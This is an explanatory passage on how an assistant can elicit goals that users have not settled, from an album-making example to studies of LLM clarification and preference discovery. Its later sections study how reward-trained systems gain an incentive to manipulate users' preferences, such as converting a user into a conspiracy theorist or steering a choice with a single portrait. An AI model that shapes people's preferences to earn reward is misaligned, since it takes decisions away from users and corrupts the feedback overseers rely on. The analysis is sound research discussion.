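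Real wedding pictures are rarely so convenient. A picture that lacks five of the features is acceptable only under the 32 rules that require none of those five. If all the rules are equally plausible, the woman will probably say no, which leaves 992 rules. A yes would leave only 32, but it is so unlikely that the question supplies only about 0.2 bits on average. The assistant therefore learns most from pictures whose verdict it cannot predict, and learns slowly if it shows her only pictures it expects her to like.

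She will also make mistakes. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The most that each answer can now supply is:

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Dividing 10 by 0.53 gives about 19, so the assistant needs at least that many answers to find the rule reliably. Simple methods need more. If the assistant tests each feature five times and goes with the majority, it needs 50 answers and gets all ten features right about 92% of the time. The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent, so the assistant should use different pictures for the five tests of each feature. Otherwise she may remember a mistaken answer and repeat it.

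### Comparisons and corrections

The woman's verdict on a single picture depends on how strict she is feeling, which matters less when she compares two. Twelve portraits make 66 pairs, but 30 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank them, because if she prefers a to b and b to c, the assistant can infer that she prefers a to c. But with these inferences, one wrong answer can misplace several portraits.

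To allow for mistakes, statisticians often give each option a score s and estimate the scores that best explain the choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a)))

If picture a scores 2 points more than picture b, she should choose a about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, she should choose it half the time. But she might split her choices evenly because she is content with either picture or because she cannot decide between them, and the fitted scores would be the same either way. The assistant should therefore let her say that she is undecided, and leave those pairs out of the calculation.

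Corrections to a draft can be even more efficient. Suppose the woman replaces one portrait with one of 20 alternatives on the screen. If she looked at all 20, that single edit provides 20 comparisons, because she has ranked the replacement above the portrait she removed and above the other 19 alternatives.

The pictures she leaves alone are weaker evidence, because a draft is a default, the option that stands if nobody acts. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein describe in *Making Better Decisions* how New Jersey and Pennsylvania offered drivers a choice between insurance with a full right to sue for pain and suffering and cheaper insurance with a limited right. The limited right was the default in New Jersey, and 79% of drivers there chose it. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 70% chose the full right. Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but people in an experiment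 also chose the full right more often when it was the default (53%) than when it was not (23%). The assistant can reduce the problem by offering two alternatives for each important page, so that the woman has to pick one.

### Finding the candidate features

The counting above assumes the right rule is one of the 1,024. If the woman cares about her mother's hands and nobody listed hands, ten answers will still single out one rule, but the wrong one.

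Asking people what matters to them helps, but they tend to leave a lot out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, gave MBA students who were looking for summer internships a week to think about what they wanted, then showed them a list of 29 possible objectives. The 28 students who finished the study ticked about 15 each, but had thought of only about 7 of those themselves. They rated the ones they had missed almost as highly as their own, at 6.8 against 7.4 on a nine-point scale.

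A list can also suggest objectives that people didn't already have. To check for this, the researchers later added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9 on average. So the students weren't approving everything, though this does not prove they already held the objectives they ticked. The assistant could show the woman a similar list for portraits, including a few items it expects her to reject. It should wait until after her first round of verdicts, so that the list cannot influence them, and then use new pictures to test any feature she ticks.

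### Ten coin tosses also leave one rule

Suppose the woman has no standard at all for portraits of her mother and answers each of the ten questions by tossing a coin. Every sequence of ten answers fits exactly one of the 1,024 rules, so the assistant will end up with a precise rule consistent with all her answers, perhaps that the portrait must have soft light and a plain background. That precision comes entirely from the number of candidate rules and questions. If she tossed the coin for all ten questions again, the assistant would almost certainly arrive at a different rule.

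The same danger exists whenever a method must produce a single answer. For example, even scores fitted to random choices will nearly always have a highest-scoring album.

One remedy is to hold back some pictures and use them to test the rule. With ten held-back pictures, someone who answers by tossing a coin will agree with the rule on at least eight only about 5% of the time. If the rule is right and the woman makes one mistake in ten on average, she will agree with it on at least eight about 93% of the time.

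This catches random answers but not a rule she made up while choosing. If she decided early on that her mother ought to be smiling and then kept choosing smiling pictures, she will pass easily. The assistant needs other tests to detect that, such as offering her wrong formulations. If several rules fit about equally well, it should report all of them, not only the one that fits slightly better.

### Keeping an open point open

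The specification of an indeterminate goal should cover all admissible rankings. The assistant does not have to list them, because a few limits may be enough, such as "her mother's feelings count for between 30% and 70%".

Decision analysts already have tools that work with partial answers of this kind. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, give the example of MACBETH, in which people describe the difference between two options in words ranging from "very weak" to "extreme". Analysts use the replies to narrow down the possible value functions, and can drop an option once another is better under every remaining function. They can also use MACBETH to propose a numerical scale that fits the replies, though a single scale doesn't show how much the replies leave undecided.

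When the admissible rankings agree, the assistant can act without asking. It can reject the album that shows the second wife blurred in a crowd, and go ahead with the pages that don't involve her.

Where the rankings disagree, it should try to keep every choice open. In *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, Gregory (2002) recommends a similar approach when people are unsure about both an ecosystem and their own priorities. Managers can try several policies on a small, reversible scale, and may sensibly pay more for a plan that is easier to change. A 20-member committee considering water flows on the Alouette River in British Columbia made flexibility and learning one of its five objectives. Its plan included studies to monitor the effects and a council that could respond to the results.

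Simpler precautions are enough for the album. The assistant can edit the best pictures of the second wife, lay out the family pages so that changing one doesn't affect the others, and find out the printer's deadline for changes. These precautions take time and may cost money, so it helps to know how bad a wrong choice would be.

### Choosing the smallest worst shortfall

Suppose the printer's deadline arrives while the woman is on a plane, and the assistant has to send something. The three albums still open to her keep their scores from the earlier invented example, where 70/30 means a weight of 70% on her mother's feelings and 30% on kindness to the second wife. The figures in brackets show how far each album falls short of the best one under the same weighting. At 70/30, for example, the group pictures score 6.0 and the best album 6.9, a shortfall of 0.9.

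| Album | 70/30 | 50/50 | 30/70 | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her out | 6.9 (0) | 5.5 (0.5) | 4.1 (2.5) | 2.5 |
| Two group pictures | 6.0 (0.9) | 6.0 (0) | 6.0 (0.6) | 0.9 |
| Full-page portrait | 3.4 (3.5) | 5.0 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 3.5 |

Decision theorists call a shortfall of this kind regret, and minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose worst regret is smallest. Here that means the group pictures. Whichever of these weightings the woman eventually settles on, that album will be at most 0.9 points worse than the best she could have had. (The same is true of the weightings in between, because an album's largest shortfall always occurs at one end of the range.)

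The obvious objection is that the assistant has now made the decision for her. She could have chosen any of the three albums, and nothing she had decided required her to choose cautiously. The rule would give the same album to another woman with the same concerns and doubts, although either of them might have thought it over and decided to leave the second wife out.

The result also depends heavily on the most extreme weightings in the set. Suppose the woman would just about accept 95/5 as well. At that weighting, leaving the second wife out scores 8.65 and the group pictures still score 6.0, so the worst shortfall for the group pictures rises to 2.65. The worst shortfall for leaving the second wife out is still 2.5, so the assistant would now have to leave her out because of a weighting the woman barely accepts. The calculation also assumes that a point lost under one weighting is as bad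 as a point lost under another, which the woman never said.

The objection describes the rule correctly, but the rule is still useful. When the assistant has to act, minimax regret is a reasonable stopgap if the assistant tells her that it made the choice and how to reverse it. The shortfalls also help it decide which open points to ask her about. If she hasn't settled the order of two nearly identical pictures and the worst shortfall is 0.1, the assistant can choose and tell her, whereas a possible shortfall of 3.5 justifies phoning her.

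### Returning the decision, and filling smaller gaps

If the woman hasn't settled whether to include her father's second wife in the album, the assistant should tell her so, show her the three albums, and explain how each affects the concerns she named. Asking "Do you want your father's second wife in the album?" would invite her to report a wish, and she may form one on the spot. The assistant should also give her the printer's deadline and say what it will do if she hasn't replied by then. When she answers, it should record her answer as a decision, with her reason if she gives one.

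If the assistant returned every open point to her, she might as well make the album herself. Lawyers have a similar problem with contracts, which economists call incomplete because the parties cannot provide for everything that might happen. If a contract of sale doesn't mention a delivery date, a court will often require delivery within a reasonable time, and may look at what is customary in the trade. An assistant can likewise fill small gaps with shared norms, such as leaving out pictures of people with their eyes shut.

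This works where people in the woman's position mostly agree and she has no particular reason to differ. Families do not agree about second wives, so the assistant could only learn from a norm what some other families do. Even for the small gaps, the assistant should keep a list that she can read and overrule.

### Asking for a price in more than one way

The linen cover needs different precautions, because the woman will probably name a price whenever someone asks for one. The assistant can ask using several procedures and report the range of her answers.

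Johnson and colleagues describe a study of prostate cancer treatments that asked 63 men aged 55 to 75 about their preferences in two ways. The men rated various states of health on a scale from death to perfect health, and they said how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. The researchers entered each set of answers into a decision model that recommended surgery or watchful waiting. The two sets of answers led to different recommendations for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on how severe the researchers assumed the cancer to be. In a study of heart disease treatments with 60 physicians, changing the procedure changed the recommendation for 60% of them.

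Only 2 of the 63 men put the states of health in the same order both times. Yet even at the worst level of disagreement, both procedures led to the same treatment for 48% of them. Contradictory answers are not a problem for a delegate if they all lead to the same action. If the woman's prices for the cover range from £25 to £80, the assistant can buy it for £20 and refuse it at £90. Between £25 and £80, she should decide for herself, knowing the actual price.

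A range drawn from two or three procedures may be too narrow, because another procedure might have produced £15 or £110. It will also be too narrow if the woman remembers her first figure. The assistant can make that less likely with questions she can't answer with the same number, such as whether she would rather have the linen cover or ten extra prints.

A delegate should also look for answers that stay the same when the question changes. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) discusses a 1979 study in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death from alcohol to be 0.91 times as bad as the standard, and the second group 0.89 times. Taken literally, these answers value the same death at $910,000 and $8,900. But the two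 groups' averages for the 34 causes correlated .94, so they largely agreed about which deaths were worse. Gregory and colleagues suggest that people had not represented these judgments in money, but accept that there may be other explanations. A delegate with such data should record the order of seriousness and treat the dollar values as open.

### Helping someone build an answer

Sometimes the principal has to produce a figure, and a range will not do. Gregory and colleagues were writing about a case of this kind. American law required polluters to pay for damage to natural resources, and economists estimated the damage by asking people how much they would pay for cleaner water or more wildlife. Gregory and colleagues argued that people had no such prices in mind, so researchers should openly help them build one. They proposed four steps:

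1. Analysts ask small groups with different interests what matters to them, and experts supply the facts. For a polluted Lake Michigan, the list might include health, commerce and scenic beauty, which the analysts break down into measures such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. People score the outcomes on each measure from 0 to 100 and say how much the different measures matter. If someone says that the full range of A matters twice as much as that of B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst checks that she thinks A matters eight times as much as C.
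3. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into money, using a part whose price is known, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.
4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which ones make a large difference to the total.

They recommend finding several prices for the conversion. In the album example, suppose the woman gives 30 points to having the linen cover, 20 points to a set of prints she would happily buy for £20, and 40 points to a frame she would happily buy for £60. The cover is then worth £30 to her based on the prints, but £45 based on the frame. With a single comparison, neither she nor the assistant would have noticed the difference.

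Gregory also suggests simpler aids, including "even swaps". Suppose an album with a linen cover and thin paper costs £120, and one with a plain cover and thick paper costs £100. If thick paper is worth £15 to the woman, she can treat the linen album as having thick paper and costing £135. Both albums now have thick paper, so she only has to decide whether linen is worth another £35. Her £15 figure may depend on how the assistant asked, but she can see exactly where it entered the calculation.

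The evidence that such aids produce better answers is thin. In 1992 Gregory and colleagues knew of nobody who had used their method to value environmental resources. Gregory later reported that many residents near Tillamook Bay in Oregon at first refused to consider trade-offs over cleaning up the estuary, but that most took part once they had a workbook setting out the pros and cons of each plan. Their participation shows that people can be willing to use a structured process, but it doesn't show that the resulting values are sound. Such aids can also make the task more stressful, as they did for adults who received fuller information about values and trade-offs in experiments with two groups of about fifty.

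*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct preferences. Bond and colleagues quote the paper on one such fault: people may try to solve the wrong problem, using options or objectives that they would not consider most critical on reflection. The guidelines depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A printer who wants to predict sales of linen covers should ask customers in much the same way as the shop does, including the misleading cues. An assistant helping the woman choose a cover should try to remove those cues.

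Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, tried to put the code into practice by training people first. Trainees start with an unrelated task, where they apply values supplied by someone else, then practise on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. In a test with two managers of oyster habitats, the managers' weights appeared to be free of the usual tendency to overweight the most important attribute. The test is only a first step because it involved just two people.

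### Does choosing the procedure choose the answer?

If a person's answer depends on the procedure, whoever chooses the procedure seems to choose the answer. Gregory and colleagues largely concede this, writing that every method of eliciting values affects those values and that theirs surely will too. They defend their method on the grounds that they keep an explicit record, so anyone can see what people took into account and challenge it. Critics have much less to examine when a survey gives only a figure.

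Johnson and colleagues make a related reply to the charge of paternalism. Every choice has a default, which is the outcome if nobody acts, and people are more likely to accept an option when it is the default, so the person who sets up a choice cannot avoid influencing it. They recommend making a treatment the default when there is strong clinical evidence for it.

Both replies show that some influence is unavoidable, but not which influence is acceptable. Clinical evidence can justify a default when one treatment is plainly better for most patients. It is less help with Johnson and colleagues' opening example, Hodgkin's disease, where many patients have to choose between six months of chemotherapy and a more intense three-month course. A patient can learn the side effects and long-term risks of each from the evidence, but not how many milder months she should accept to avoid three harsh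 ones. A default would influence that judgment without giving her a reason for it.

We can at least rule out some procedures. Opening with a price of £100 is a bad procedure because the woman would not offer that price as a reason for her answer and would probably discount it if she knew its effect. She would have no such complaint about seeing the two covers side by side. Several acceptable procedures may still give different answers, and then the objection has some force. The assistant can show her those answers and let her choose among them, which makes the result her decision, though not one that existed before. Someone who profits from a particular answer, as the printer does, should not pick the procedure.

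### When the method does not suit the goal

Each strategy causes a different kind of error when a delegate uses it on the wrong kind of goal.

| Strategy | Tacit goal | Indeterminate goal | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn one rule from verdicts** | Suitable, if the rule also predicts verdicts on new cases | *False precision:* the delegate treats a guess about an open point as the principal's standard | *Frozen cue:* the delegate learns the effect of its own question and applies it again later |
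| **Keep several rankings and return open points** | *Needless deferral:* the principal has to decide what she had already settled, or gets a compromise she would have rejected on sight | Suitable, if the delegate doesn't return too many small points | *Premature narrowing:* the delegate takes her first figure as settled and rules out answers that were still open |
| **Build an answer with a structured aid** | *Overwriting:* the principal replaces a working standard with weights she can explain | *Hidden decision:* a total score settles the open weighting, and she takes it for a result | Suitable, if the delegate records the procedure and reports the range |

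False precision is probably the easiest of these errors to miss, because a finished specification looks much the same whether or not the principal had settled what is in it. She can see needless deferral because she has to answer the extra questions.

### A plan for the album

The order of the work matters, because some questions can spoil the answers to others. The assistant could proceed as follows:

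1. It collects verdicts on about 50 portraits before asking for any reasons, then asks the woman to judge ten more that it held back. Only after the first round does it show her a list of possible features or suggest phrases such as "at eye level".
2. It asks about the linen cover before she sees any price, starting with comparisons between the cover and other extras. Then it finds out which amounts she would certainly pay and which she certainly wouldn't. If the printer's price falls between them, it uses an even swap or a familiar purchase to help her decide.
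3. It lays out every page on which her admissible rankings agree, and fills the small gaps with ordinary conventions.
4. It prepares all three versions of the pages with the second wife and sends them to the woman well before the deadline. If she has not replied when the printer needs the files, it sends the group pictures and tells her that it chose them.

The specification should keep these results apart. For the portraits, it should contain the rule and the approved and rejected pictures, so that the woman can correct the rule later. For the second wife, it should contain the three albums until she chooses, and then her choice and the date. For the cover, it should contain the range and the questions that produced it, so that nobody mistakes £45 for a price she had always been willing to pay.

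## Language-model assistants and users with unclear goals

An assistant must notice that a user has left something open before it can ask about it. Language models rarely ask unless told to, so developers have begun training them to ask. This training requires a user to answer the questions, but recruiting people for thousands of conversations is expensive, so a second language model usually plays the user. Its instructions describe what the user wants, and in most recent work the description is complete.

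### Requests with the details taken out

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the VagueBench benchmark from more than 100,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. They kept the 4,930 that contained enough information to work with. Language models listed the aims and details in each request, on average six or so, and then wrote two vaguer versions of it. One hides what the user wants done, and the other also hides most of the details.

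In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and ideally with a private room. The vaguest version of the request is "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user has the full list of requirements and reveals one only when the assistant asks about it. If the assistant asks about anything else, it gets a stock reply chosen at random, such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".

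None of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested began with a question on more than 11% of the vague requests. Instructing one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask questions raised its rate on the vaguest requests from 2.0% to 47.2%, but it also asked questions on 42.8% of complete requests. Zhang and colleagues' own training method produced rates of 91.2% on the vaguest requests and 5.2% on complete ones.

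This is useful training for dealing with people who leave details out. But the original users had typed all the details themselves, so they could state them. Like the woman who forgot to mention that she wanted no pictures of the speeches, they had goals that were neither tacit nor indeterminate. Zhang and colleagues also discarded requests with too few details to remove, and some of those probably came from people who had not decided on any details.

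The stock replies cause a further problem. When a real user says "I haven't decided yet", the assistant learns that the point is open, but in VagueBench the same reply means only that the assistant asked about something that wasn't on the list. The training method counts these questions as wasted turns, so a model could learn to avoid the questions that would show it what a real user has left open.

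Two human judges agreed that nearly all the vague requests called for a question, but they saw each request beside its complete version, so they already knew that information was missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, and say that they kept the hidden preferences fixed to make the test reproducible.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses planning problems, such as stacking blocks. A person wants several things to be true at the end, and the researchers randomly delete some of them from the robot's copy of the goal. The tested model has to work out what is missing, partly from the plan the person expects the robot to follow. None of the models asked any questions when they were told only to name the goals. When they were told to ask, another model that had been given the full goal answered, and this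 greatly improved the results on some kinds of problem. Because the missing goals were ones the researchers had deleted, the experiment doesn't test cases where the person never settled on a goal.

Other recent tests make the same assumption. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) receives the instruction "You know what you meant". *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the benefit of asking by giving any run that includes a clarifying question the average result of three runs with the complete request, as if asking always restored everything missing. Even *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which simulates users whose requests change, starts with a problem that has a known answer, makes it the final request, and works backwards to construct the earlier ones.

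### A simulated user who cannot answer yet

CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) trains a model to account for how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation. It simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards replies that lead to good results. In its document-editing test, the simulated user has a finished article in mind and the assistant has to help reproduce it.

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for users who cannot describe the piece of writing they want. In their opening example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. She suggests "maybe a unique tone?" but cannot say which tone. She then finds one draft too emotional and a cooler one too distant. After rejecting both, she realises that she wants an essay that reveals a lot about her but shows little emotion.

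To simulate such a user, DiscoverLLM starts from a finished story, news article or drawing. A language model lists the specific requirements that the piece meets, such as including a tabby cat, and makes them gradually more general, so that the tabby cat becomes a cat, then a pet, then an animal. It then arranges the requirements into trees, with the general ones at the top. Each piece yields about 27 requirements in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked 314 of the links in these trees and found that 86% connected requirements about the same aspect of the work.

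At any moment, each requirement is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and this determines what the simulated user can say about it:

- **Discovered:** she can ask for it directly ("I want it to be about a cat").
- **Emerging:** she can only hint ("maybe a smaller, more domestic animal?").
- **Undiscovered:** she can say that something is wrong with the subject, but not what would be better.

A user can discover a requirement only after discovering the more general one above it. Discovery is immediate if the assistant asks about the requirement specifically or produces a draft that meets it. Near misses help more slowly. Each one adds 0.25 to a score, which is compared with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each requirement. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the assistant offers a dog and a rabbit. The score of 0.5 is too low, so it is subtracted from the threshold,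 leaving 0.1. One more near miss then moves "cat" from undiscovered to emerging.

The assistant earns a point for each newly discovered requirement and loses up to one point for a long reply:

reward = newly discovered requirements − min(0.001 × tokens above 250, 1)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A 650-token reply that reveals two requirements earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while one that reveals none earns at most zero, however well written.

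Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In each simulated conversation, two other assistants each replied at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply with the higher reward. Some versions of the models learned to imitate the chosen replies, some learned from pairs of chosen and rejected replies, and some did both in succession. One version of Qwen then learned from the rewards given to its own replies.

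### What the training improved

The main measure, a discovery score, is based on how many requirements the simulated user has discovered after five turns. It excludes requirements that all or none of the tested models revealed, so a score of 45 doesn't mean 45% of the whole tree. The table shows the best trained version for each task.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
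| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (also based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, best DiscoverLLM version | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, best DiscoverLLM version | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

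Qwen improved most clearly in creative writing, from 39.0 with instructions alone to 45.2. Llama gained nothing in technical writing, though it reached the same score with shorter replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that news articles share conventions that a writer has to get right first, and that the trained model wasted turns varying them. Picking the best version for each task makes the method look more reliable than it is. In drawing, one trained version of Qwen scored 42.6, well below the untrained model.

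Discovering a requirement doesn't ensure that the final piece will meet it. The version of Llama with the best discovery score in creative writing met 28.4% of the most specific requirements in its final stories, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. No model met more than 39% on any of the three tasks, even though the measure ignored requirements that no model met.

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues say this is because it mainly asked clarifying questions, which their simulated users could not answer. But Zhang and colleagues found that it opened with a question on fewer than 5% of VagueBench's vague requests. Both findings may be right, because Zhang and colleagues looked at only the first reply and covered a wider range of requests. DiscoverLLM also beat CollabLLM on the document-editing test, where the simulated user knows exactly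 what she wants, so showing people concrete options may work well even when their goals are settled.

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person. Some participants felt that DiscoverLLM "knew my needs", while others found its options overwhelming.

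### What the simulated user has settled

The simulated users have something close to a tacit goal, because the finished story already determines their judgments, even though they cannot yet explain them. If a user's story contains a cat, whether the assistant begins with a dog or a rabbit may affect how soon she asks for the cat, but neither opening can lead her to prefer the dog.

When a user's goal is unformed, the assistant's first suggestion could change the goal she settles on. Someone who has no idea what her poem should be about might see the suggestion of a dog, remember one she had as a child, and write happily about it. If the first suggestion had been a lighthouse, she might have written just as happily about that. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't model this effect.

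To check their assumptions, they searched the 75 real conversations for users who reversed an earlier preference, such as asking for free verse and later for rhyme, and found only four cases. A language model had picked out the likely cases for people to check, so it may have missed some. The result is reasonable evidence for the narrow assumption that users seldom drop a requirement within one conversation once they have discovered it. It isn't evidence that they held the requirement beforehand, because people tend to stick to constructed preferences too. The students who priced wine after thinking about their social security numbers were also consistent afterwards.

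Participants' remarks that DiscoverLLM knew their needs are equally ambiguous. A participant might say this because the model suggested something she had wanted all along, or because she liked the suggestion and adopted it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly varying the first suggestion across participants and checking whether their final choices varied with it.

### The same reward without a fixed tree

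If a developer trained an assistant on real users, who have no tree, and gave it a point for each new requirement a user expressed, the formula would be almost the same. But it would reward the assistant for any preference it could get people to adopt.

To help the woman decide about her father's second wife, the assistant could show her all three albums and explain how each affects the concerns she named. If 20% of people in her position would then settle the matter that day, to use an invented figure, this approach earns 0.2 points on average. If the assistant instead showed her a single tender portrait of the second wife, and 60% (also invented) would say they wanted it on a full page, it would earn 0.6. An unflattering picture that made 70% leave the second wife out would earn even more. The reward doesn't depend on which album she chooses, but it favours whatever gets her to choose quickly,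 and the assistant earns nothing if she takes a night to think.

Using the original reward with real users would also give the assistant an incentive to discourage them from dropping requirements. The reward is the change in the number of discovered requirements, minus a length penalty. Simulated users never drop a requirement, so the change is never negative. A real user might drop one without replacing it, and the assistant would then lose a point.

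In Kim and colleagues' training, the tree prevents all of this because a preference outside it earns no points. The fixed goal makes their users unrealistic, but it is also a safeguard. The trained model may still behave the same way with real people, however. If it has learned to offer three vivid directions, it will offer them to a writer who has none in mind, and she may simply pick one.

### When the system can change the judge

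*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had already argued in 2019 that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. If the person judges each step as she is at that moment, the system's total is:

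R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so showing him the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system scores higher by converting him than by doing nothing.

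Judging the steps by a different version of Bob's preferences does not fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the four below.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does to Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has three steps or more | Later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even in one step | His original wishes don't count |
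| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

They liken standard RLHF to the second row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it has already influenced them. Satisfaction ratings at the end of a conversation have the same weakness. A woman whom the assistant had steered towards the full-page portrait might well rate the conversation 9 out of 10.

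DiscoverLLM rewards each turn separately, so the assistant gains nothing from a long campaign to change users' minds. But Carroll and colleagues show that even a system that considers only one step can have an incentive to influence people. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's satisfaction at once and damages her trust later, so only a system that considers later steps would avoid it. In the album example, a single portrait was enough to influence the user.

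The comparison with Bob is limited because Bob had already decided that he didn't want conspiracy theories, and the system overrode that preference. The woman has not decided what to do about the second wife. If the assistant steers her towards one album, it violates no earlier preference, so judging by "the woman at the start" gives no answer. But she still loses the chance to decide for reasons of her own.

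### Experiments with real users

Conversations with language models can change what people say matters to them, even when the model isn't arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to support people's reasoning without recommending an answer. Every conversation began with the same message, so that the model would not simply agree with a view the person had just expressed. For comparison, other people read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma in the same interface but could not reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus.

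The comparison group helps separate the effect of talking to a model from the effect of reading its prose. But the shift doesn't show that people's values had been unsettled. The conversation may have brought personal considerations to mind, as the earlier question about American reporters reminded people of fairness, and the effect may have faded when people stopped thinking about those considerations. Even a temporary effect matters if someone decides while it lasts. The woman might approve the album for printing at the end of the conversation, before her priorities could return to normal.

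Longer use may affect what people want from the assistant itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day randomised trial in which participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal matters. Using the chatbot changed these choices even when people had not chosen to use it for support. A developer that looked only at the later answers might not realise that its product had helped create the demand it seemed to be meeting.

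### Influence that people ask for

One could reply that nobody can help an undecided person without influencing her, and that people often want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, and that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, the numbers could stay the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with lessons that a student dislikes at first and later loves.

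Saracay and colleagues provide some evidence that shoppers want this kind of help. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as neckline and material, and let them request examples or a technical explanation instead of answering. Everyone requested one or the other at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it cannot show whether the examples helped people recognise a preference they already had or gave them a new one. But the participants had asked for the examples, whereas the woman had not asked for the opening price of £100.

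Assistants can also serve users badly by volunteering too little. In Saracay and colleagues' simulated shopping test, GPT-5.2 helped the user find the right item 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, but 27.7% of the time when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models regularly volunteered explanations.

Saying which influence is welcome is harder. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of the people surveyed objected to AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% did not necessarily approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

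One way to judge an assistant's influence is to compare it with the influence of a process people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses topics and proposals from Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their views. If people's views change in a similar way after talking to a model, we have some reason to think that the model helped them deliberate. This could work for questions of public policy, but cases like the woman's album have no Deliberative Poll to use for comparison.

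*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the amount of influence instead, by measuring how far a person's preferences move and capping the movement both in any one step and in total. This suits people like Bob, whose preferences were settled. For someone undecided, any decision is a large movement, and the distance is the same whether she thought about it overnight or gave in to a tender portrait. The paper partly allows for this, because it focuses on changes the system causes and suggests comparing them with a suitable baseline, such as those a human tutor would have caused.

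A developer with many users could estimate such a baseline by randomizing which options the assistant shows first. If users' final choices mostly match the options they saw first, the assistant is creating many of the preferences it appears to discover.
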